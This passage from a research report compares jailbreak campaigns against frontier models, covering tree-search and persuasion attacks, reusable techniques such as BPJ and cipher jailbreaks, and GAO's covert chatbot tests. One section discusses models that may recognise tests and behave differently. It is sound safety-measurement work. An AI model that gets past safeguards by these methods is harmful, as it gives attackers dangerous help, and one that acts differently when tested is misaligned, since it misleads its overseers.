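Other developers make similar changes. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, measures how models respond to dangerous and harmless biology prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% within three months because Google had started refusing some requests at the API. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' scores stayed flat over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%.

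### AI4I's comparison of three models

The main comparison in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* combines tree search and persuasion. Fable 5 gave harmful help in 2.72% of 15,652 attempts, Opus 4.8 in 5.76%, and Fable 5.1, the newest model, in 8.19%.

The table applies the seven checks to this comparison.

| Check | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 and the other two |
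|---|---|---|
| Requests | Same | Same |
| Attacks | Same | Same |
| Attacker | Same | Newer model for Fable 5.1 |
| Budget | Same limits, but more false stops on Opus 4.8 | Same limits, but fewest false stops on Fable 5.1 |
| Settings | Same gateway, different filters | Same gateway, different filters, months apart |
| Judge | Same scorer and panel | Same panel, different scorer in tree search |
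| Unit | Success per attempt | Success per attempt |

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the cleaner one, despite the different filters and the unmeasured judging errors.

In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers some of the requests that Fable 5's filters block. If this had also happened in AI4I's tests, some of the responses recorded as Fable 5's would have come from Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity results suggest it did not, because Opus 4.8 gave harmful help in 9.2% of those attempts and Fable 5 in only 0.3%.

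### Different weaknesses

The next table gives each model's success rate by category, with tree search and persuasion combined. The rates are calculated from Franco's counts and the category sizes.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy and data | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Safety and physical harm | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
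| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Information and political manipulation | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Content and cultural | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Decision and cognitive | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Judging by the jailbreak counts, Fable 5 is the most robust model in eight of the ten categories, not nine as Franco writes, because Opus 4.8 had 37 jailbreaks in information and political manipulation and Fable 5 had 41. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, as is Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 in child safety (75 jailbreaks against 77).

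Opus 4.8's weaknesses are clearest in technical subjects. It gave harmful help in 26.7% of attempts on phishing and ransomware and 21.9% on exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Neither Fable model had a confirmed jailbreak in exploit development. Opus 4.8 also gave harmful help in 19.8% of attempts on evading age checks, which contributes to its high rate of harmful help in child safety.

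Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Violent or gory content and insulting or harassing speech were both above 27%. Franco suggests that it is easy to give a plausible professional excuse for asking about these subjects, such as being on a compliance team studying fraud or being a novelist writing a violent scene. The results by attack fit this explanation, since persuasion accounts for 564 of the 856 additional jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5.

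Fable 5 was the most robust model overall, but misinformation was its weak point. On that subject, 13 of 60 jailbreak attempts succeeded (21.7%), the highest rate of the three models. Those attempts covered only 30 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 34%. Persuasion succeeded only twice in the whole information category, so tree search must have worked on at least 11 of the 30 misinformation requests.

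### Child safety between releases

The success rate of tree-search attacks on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% for Fable 5 to 5.49% for Fable 5.1, while the rate over the whole list of requests rose from 5.02% to 8.75%. Franco concludes that a single release can improve robustness in one area and weaken it in others, so an operator who upgrades should not rely on the previous version's test results.

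The number of jailbreaks fell from 76 to 41, a 46% drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Franco correctly says the number "nearly halved" in one place, but says in two others that it fell by more than half.

Persuasion almost completely offset the improvement under tree search. It produced one child-safety jailbreak against Fable 5 and 34 against Fable 5.1, so the combined totals were 77 and 75. Franco presents the tree-search result as evidence that targeted fixes work, but an attacker who could use either method would have had about as many successes against the new model as against the old one. The results also don't show that Anthropic made a targeted fix. The different in-loop scorer in Fable 5.1's tree search may also have contributed to the fall in tree-search jailbreaks, if it was less likely to flag harmful responses about children.

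### Did the newer attacker cause the rise?

The newer attacker may write better prompts than the one AI4I used on the other two models, which would make Fable 5.1 look weaker for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. Franco acknowledges this and gives three arguments that the attacker does not explain the whole gap.

Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5 under persuasion, by a factor of 18, or 14 among answered attempts. It also did somewhat worse under tree search, even with blank responses excluded. Franco's account differs slightly, giving the persuasion factor as 16 and reporting no tree-search gap once blank responses are excluded. One argument against a better attacker being the explanation is that it should help about equally with every attack.

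The corrected numbers still partly support the argument. Fable 5.1's tree-search rate is 1.7 times Fable 5's. If the newer attacker had raised both the tree-search and persuasion rates by that factor, a tenfold difference in persuasion would remain between the models. But this assumes that a better attacker helps equally with both methods. It could easily help more with persuasion, because an attacker that writes poorly can recover from bad prompts in tree search but has little chance to do so in persuasion.

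Franco also argues that a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer, yet Fable 5.1 did better on child safety under tree search. This suggests something other than the attacker changed. But Anthropic could have improved child safety while a better attacker raised the other rates, so this result does not limit how much the attacker contributed elsewhere. Child safety also improved only under tree search, where the scorer changed, and got worse under persuasion, where the scorer stayed the same.

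The remaining argument is that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family of models. But size is a poor guide to skill across generations, and AI4I switched because the older attacker was no longer the strongest available. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports an older experiment that shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. Four reasoning models attacked nine target models in conversation, using the same 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 drew responses with the highest harm rating on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B, also a very large model, did so on about 13%. The differences between AI4I's two attackers are probably smaller, but nobody has measured them.

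A better reason to believe that the models differ is that the older attacker could already write effective persuasion prompts. It succeeded 235 times against Opus 4.8 but only 33 times against Fable 5. The newer attacker could explain the whole persuasion gap between the Fable models only if it were 18 times as successful as the older one against the same target, which is possible but seems unlikely. The in-loop scorer does not explain the gap either, since it was the same for both models and flagged about 60 persuasion responses from Fable 5 and about 830 from Fable 5.1.

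The tree-search gap is less certain. About 260 of Fable 5's searches ended on a response that the panel later rejected. If all of them had continued and succeeded, Fable 5's rate would have been 8.4%, close to Fable 5.1's 8.75%. That is an extreme case, but if the newer attacker was also somewhat better, that could account for the remaining difference.

The same doubts apply to comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5.1, although Franco discusses the attacker only for the two Fable models. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1's rate was 2.5 times Opus 4.8's, and a better attacker could explain that gap much more easily than the one between the Fable models. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 had nearly equal tree-search rates, and which one ranks higher overall depends on how many judges have to agree. AI4I's results therefore support the claim that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade than Fable 5, but they don't establish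 that it is less robust than Opus 4.8.

Part of the change may come from the filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Looser filters would let through more attacks as well as more harmless requests. Filter changes do not explain much of the persuasion gap, because it remains large among the attempts that each model answered.

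Franco notes that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question. However, Fable 5's safeguards have since changed, so the new results would mix the effect of the attacker with the effect of those changes. A cleaner design would run both attackers against both Fable models in the same week, with the same scorer. Using persuasion on 1,000 requests per pairing could be enough, since AI4I's published rates imply about four successes for the older attacker on Fable 5 and 76 for the newer one on Fable 5.1. If the newer attacker also succeeded about 76 times on Fable 5, the attacker would explain the gap, whereas about four successes would mean that the model or its filters explain it.

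### Two findings about Fable 5

AI4I confirmed 620 harmful responses from Fable 5, while FAR.AI tried 1,500 techniques and found no universal jailbreak. These results can both be correct because AI4I counted individual harmful responses, while FAR.AI looked for a single technique that works on many requests. AI4I's tree search writes new prompts for every request, so a success on one request does not show that the same wording would work on another. A reusable technique with tree search's 5% success rate would work on about four of the 72 requests in a FAR.AI domain, and a universal jailbreak must work on at least 54.

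The studies also covered mostly different subjects. Only six of AI4I's 620 confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 were in cybersecurity, the one category that clearly overlaps with FAR.AI's domains. Most of the rest were in areas such as hate speech, bad advice and child safety, which FAR.AI left out. Fable 5 was therefore very hard to jailbreak on cybersecurity in both studies.

FAR.AI's methods would also tend to produce fewer successful jailbreaks, since it used only static attacks, which almost never worked on Fable 5 in AI4I's campaign either. Timing could matter too. AI4I first published its Fable 5 results on June 15, before the new classifier that Poireault describes, while FAR.AI's second round of testing took place in mid-July.

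It is unknown whether any of AI4I's successful prompts contain a reusable technique. AI4I could find out by applying each prompt's framing to other requests and counting how many it works on. A framing that worked on more than 75% of the requests in one category would be a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's standard.

### Where current models stand

Neither study covers the models released in November 2026. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has results for three of them, on private sets of single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Each figure is the chance that one attempt breaks the model's safeguards.

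| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models faced the same benchmarks, so their rates are much easier to compare with each other than with AI4I's. Gemini 4 Neon's chemical rate is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% and Fable 5.1's 8.19% come from different requests, attacks and judges, so the lower figure does not establish that Gemini 4 Neon is safer.

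Gray Swan also publishes break rates from competitions in which people attack anonymous models, with each message counted as one attempt. In a contest held from November 16 to 27, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The choice of attacker also matters when the attackers are people. In one set of competition results covering 26 models, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model, but only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded.

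SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) uses another unit, the share of requests refused. The group tested several versions of the model, with and without OpenAI's biology classifiers, on requests for help with evading screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused. An early version without the classifiers rarely did, so the model's own training had a weakness that didn't show when the classifiers were on. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. A test of the production system alone would have given the same result before and after the fix.

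Anthropic found no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, according to its system card. This finding covers only the worst kind of failure, so it does not conflict with AI4I's 1,282 confirmed jailbreaks of the same model. Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards, and results were mixed compared with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest pair also shares one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards for Fable. A score for Mythos 5.2 would therefore not show how often Fable 5.2's filters stop an attack.

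Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports the share of responses that were harmless, which is closer to 100% minus an ASR than to a refusal rate. On single prompts, this share was slightly lower than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations, and about the same on child safety. Anthropic's comparison of its own models thus shows mixed changes, similar to those AI4I found between the two Fable releases.

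## What a campaign's rate says about real misuse

A campaign's rate alone is not enough to establish how secure a model is in general, how much harm it does in daily use, or how much help a criminal could get from it, though people use it to judge all three.

### Attacks the campaign left out

A low ASR shows that a model resisted the attacks in the test, but a different attack may still work almost every time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when testers used the reusable technique in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The technique worked in every domain they tried.

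Much larger campaigns also leave out some attacks. Timm and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated search for reusable jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls BPJ the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tried it on three older Claude models protected by classifiers, and 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier. They used only 25 harmful biology requests, and an exchange counted as getting past even if the model itself refused. Still, FAR.AI's count of zero universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show whether BPJ would work on them.

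Skilled people can find attacks that no campaign includes. By December 2025, Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it tried, though he reports that the time needed varied widely, even for a single model. One took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvement in the strongest safeguards to targeted investment, because general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' robustness in a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan. The times are a year old and Davies calls them a rough measure, but they are a good reason not to apply a model's rate in one domain to another.

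The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested four consumer chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that in less than 12 hours, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini each produced information that could help someone plan an attack. Two tests were about explosives and two were about the electrical grid. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO did not reveal which chatbot gave which results, so the tests can't be used to rank the companies.

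According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full GAO report, the investigators first tried prewritten prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised follow-up messages based on each chatbot's answers, and these worked. A campaign that used only the prewritten prompts would have reported an ASR of zero for every product.

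Brinsa writes that OpenAI later reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and told GAO that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO, however, judged the information from every chatbot sufficient to plan an attack. Both judgements could be correct, because the two organisations applied different standards. Counting single responses can also miss a failure, since an attacker may be able to assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable.

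### Multiplying the rate by daily traffic

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco makes the opposite mistake, arguing that with "millions of interactions per day", success rates like those in AI4I's campaign amount to a steady stream of harmful outputs.

If ten million daily interactions each had Fable 5.1's 8.19% chance of producing harmful help, the model would give harmful help 819,000 times a day. But the 8.19% applies to harmful requests under automated attack, while most people ask for help with things like emails, homework or code. The calculation needs another factor:

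Harmful responses per day = interactions × share that are attack attempts × success rate per attempt

If one interaction in 10,000 were an attack attempt like AI4I's, there would be about 82 harmful responses a day, and if it were one in a million, there would be less than one. AI4I's campaign could not measure this share, because the researchers chose every request. The number of attacks also depends on how many attackers there are and how persistent they are. If a million more people started using a model for homework, the number of interactions would rise and the share that are attacks would fall, but the number of harmful responses would not change.

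AI4I's rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often chatbots help ordinary users who ask for something harmful. Plain requests might succeed less often than disguised ones, but chatbots can also give harmful help without any automated search. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests from late 2025 that simulated users planning shootings, assassinations and bombings. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses, far above any of AI4I's overall rates. The standard for harm was probably looser than AI4I's, since the article's examples include ChatGPT offering campus maps to a user who had asked about school violence.

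Franco also writes that the harmful outputs are "reachable by anyone willing to iterate", and the results support this claim much better. Tree search succeeded on 8.52% of requests against Opus 4.8, so an attacker who drew requests at random from AI4I's list would need about 12 on average for a first success. With one search per request, that is fewer than 300 queries to the model. Against Fable 5, the attacker would need about 20 requests and fewer than 500 queries. Persuasion against Fable 5.1 would take even fewer queries, with about 13 requests and one to five prompts for each.

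Young's TEMPEST replication cost about 8 cents per query to the target, including the attacker model and the judge. At that price, a first success against Opus 4.8 would cost a little over $20. The real cost would probably be higher, since Young tested mostly open-weight models. Franco says AI4I's whole campaign took days instead of months and needed no human expert to write the prompts.

This is the number of searches it takes to get harmful help with at least one request on the list. A person who wants one particular answer may need far more searches if the request is one of the harder ones.

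Attackers can also switch models. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who meet strong safeguards in one model could look for another that will help. A low rate for Fable 5 therefore does not measure how much real-world harm its safeguards prevent, because some of the people it refuses will switch to another model. How much they lose by switching depends on how good that model's help is.

### Whether the answers are any use

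A judge can decide that a response is harmful without knowing whether its instructions would work. Franco concedes that AI4I's panel may give too much credit to fluent responses that contain nothing usable. Checking the instructions takes expertise, and for many requests, trying them out would be dangerous or illegal.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They took maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions and made models treat them as forbidden. For some models they did this with instructions or extra training, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku they reworded the maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that a model loses:

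Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only questions the model answered, so refusals do not raise the tax. On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B normally scored about 94%. With PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, the tax was 91%, which implies that only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were correct. Other attacks, including one that fills the prompt with example answers, barely reduced accuracy. The tax was not clearly related to how often an attack succeeded. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and tree search both got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%, depending on the attack.

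Zhu and colleagues found much smaller losses in accuracy on newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions, most of them about biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. With BPJ, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

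The two studies appear to disagree about whether more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no such pattern in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, while Zhu and colleagues found a strong one. The difference probably comes from the attacks. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which the model must decode before it can answer. In the transcripts they checked from three models, decoding success was closely related to accuracy, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. PAIR and tree search lose details by rewriting the question, and a more capable target cannot recover them.

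This matters for AI4I's results because PAIR and tree search produced most of its confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates, so their 7.7% does not apply to those attacks. The 91% is also a poor guide because it comes from an older model and from maths problems, where changing one number makes the answer wrong. Rewriting a request for an explanation may harm the answer much less. To measure the jailbreak tax for AI4I's attacks, researchers could train a current model to refuse harmless biology questions, run tree search on those questions and mark the answers.

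FAR.AI's static combinations are closer to the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested. In that study, jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to cause larger losses, so stacking several techniques could make the answers worse. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on a multi-step task. A jailbroken model may therefore give nearly everything it knows to someone who wants a fact, but much less to someone who wants it to plan and carry out a project.

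Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. Their evidence is limited because all the models came from Anthropic, the questions were harmless, and most of the jailbreaks no longer defeat the company's classifiers. But Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting did better on every set of questions when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker might therefore prefer a jailbroken strong model to a weaker one that answers freely, so the strong model's safeguards are worth having even when such alternatives exist.

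GAO checked more directly whether the chatbots' answers were useful. According to Brinsa, investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, and visited some of the places the chatbots had suggested. They did not test every step, due to safety and time constraints. GAO's standard was that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, though the attack might still fail.

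GAO also acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, the main benefit to an attacker is speed, and a judge that looks only for secret or highly technical content would miss it. A controlled test could measure the time saved by giving a second group the same task without a chatbot.

Tests in which a model takes actions, instead of only writing, have a similar limit. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model finished a simulated attack on a company network. The network had no defenders and the test did not penalise actions that would trigger security alerts, so the result shows what the model can do in favourable conditions.

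### Testing the API and testing the product

AI4I and FAR.AI both accessed the models through APIs, but most people use a chatbot app or another company's product. The study did not model system prompts (standing instructions that a product gives the model) or monitoring, and Franco expects these to reduce real-world success further.

An API also gives attackers more freedom. Timm and colleagues list the parts of the input that a jailbreak can change, including the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation and tool descriptions. A developer using an API can often set all of these, while a chatbot user usually controls only their own messages. Some of FAR.AI's attacks would therefore be impossible in a chatbot app. But GAO tested the apps with whatever system prompts and filters the companies had in place, and got past the safeguards on all four. The companies have since updated their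 products, so those results may not hold for current versions.

### Account bans

Automated campaigns provide very little information about account enforcement, because their success rates are calculated as if an attacker could keep trying indefinitely. A real attacker may lose the account before succeeding.

Quick bans can make a large difference. Against Fable 5, each tree search on a randomly chosen request had a 5.02% chance of success. An attacker whose account lasted three requests would have a 14% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% for ten requests and 92% for 50. If every account lasted only three requests, an attacker would need about seven accounts on average to succeed once, so the protection would depend on how difficult it is to open new ones.

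There is little evidence that companies ban attackers in time. Brinsa reports that one company suspended GAO's covert account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, when the investigators already had the information, and GAO could not tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors.

AI4I's campaign should have been much easier to notice. Tree search alone could have sent Opus 4.8 more than 180,000 queries, and the study carries a notice that Anthropic did not authorise it. Franco reports other interruptions to the campaign, but no ban. Anthropic may not have noticed the traffic, or may have noticed it and let it continue. The queries also went through a hosted gateway, which could have made them harder to trace to a single customer. The lack of a reported ban is weak evidence about what would happen to a criminal with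 an ordinary account, but it gives no reason to assume that a mass attacker would soon be stopped.

Enforcement probably works better against people searching for a jailbreak than against people using one. An automated search sends many prompts that the filters block, which leaves a clear pattern. Someone who copies a working jailbreak may need only a few prompts, none of which a filter flags. Once a jailbreak has spread, banning the person who found it does little, because it will work from any account until the developer fixes the weakness.

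### If the model recognises the test

Campaign prompts often differ from real conversations. The requests tend to be short and blunt and include no personal history, and one attacker model may write thousands of disguised requests in a similar style. A model could recognise such prompts as a test and behave differently from how it behaves with users.

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which could bias the measured refusal rate in either direction. It might refuse more often because its training included many similar tests, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also comply more often because it infers that nobody will get hurt, and the campaign would then overstate the risk. Using the same prompts for every model does not remove this bias, because some models may detect tests better than others.

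Franco does not report checking whether models recognized that they were being tested. Researchers could ask a model for the same information in two ways, once worded like a benchmark and once as part of a realistic conversation. A difference in success rates would show that the form of the request matters, though it might have causes other than test recognition. If a model writes out its reasoning, researchers could also count how often it mentions being tested and compare its refusals in those cases with the rest.

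GAO tested the chatbots covertly, which removed some of the obvious signs of a test. The investigators used individual subscriptions and invented identities, which Brinsa describes as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. The companies could not prepare, and the chatbots received conversations that developed over time instead of a list of benchmark requests. However, covert testing is slow, and four tests cannot measure rates as precisely as a campaign of thousands of requests can.

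### How published tests lose value

Developers can train a model or a filter to stop a published attack, so Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the techniques they borrowed. They also suggest that developers could improve safeguards by training on millions of prompts generated by their system, which combines techniques. That would be a good use of it, but a high score on the same test would then be weaker evidence of how well the safeguards stop attacks from outside the system.

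The failure of GAO's prewritten prompts and the near-total failure of AI4I's six static transformations both fit this pattern, but they might never have worked well on these products. Running the same prompts on models from 2023 or 2024 would help show whether the attacks have become less effective over time.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* points out that developers cannot patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so a published jailbreak will keep working on those copies indefinitely. A new release can fix the weakness, but attackers can keep using the old one.

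Lists of requests can also become less useful. If a developer trains a model to refuse the exact requests on a public list, attacks may succeed less often on that list while similar requests remain just as easy to jailbreak. AI4I's list comes largely from a benchmark published in 2025, so this could have affected its results. The newest model, Fable 5.1, shows no sign of a strong effect, since attacks using the same requests had a higher overall success rate against it than against Fable 5. But the two models faced different attackers, and other changes could hide a smaller effect.

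Private requests make this kind of training much harder. Researchers can also check a public list by writing new private requests of the same kind and comparing the rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between, say, 8.5% on new requests and 5% on published ones, they would need about 800 of each. FAR.AI's expert-reviewed list has 180 requests, so writing 800 private requests of the same quality would take more than four times as much work.

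Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could read the questions in *JailbreakRadar*, which let them show that many were harmless. When the list is private, outsiders have to trust that the requests are harmful and that the judges graded the answers sensibly. Letting independent reviewers inspect the whole list under a confidentiality agreement would solve part of this problem. Publishing a random sample would let everyone else check the list's quality, but the published requests would have to be retired.

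Even a private list does not stay entirely private, because testers of a closed model have to send their requests to its developer's servers. The developer could find them in its logs, especially if it knows which account the testers use. FAR.AI also shared unredacted transcripts of some successful attacks with the companies concerned, which helps them fix the weaknesses but exposes the requests. Testers therefore have to keep replacing their requests, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. They can restore the comparison by running the new list on older models too, if the developers still offer those models with the same safeguards.
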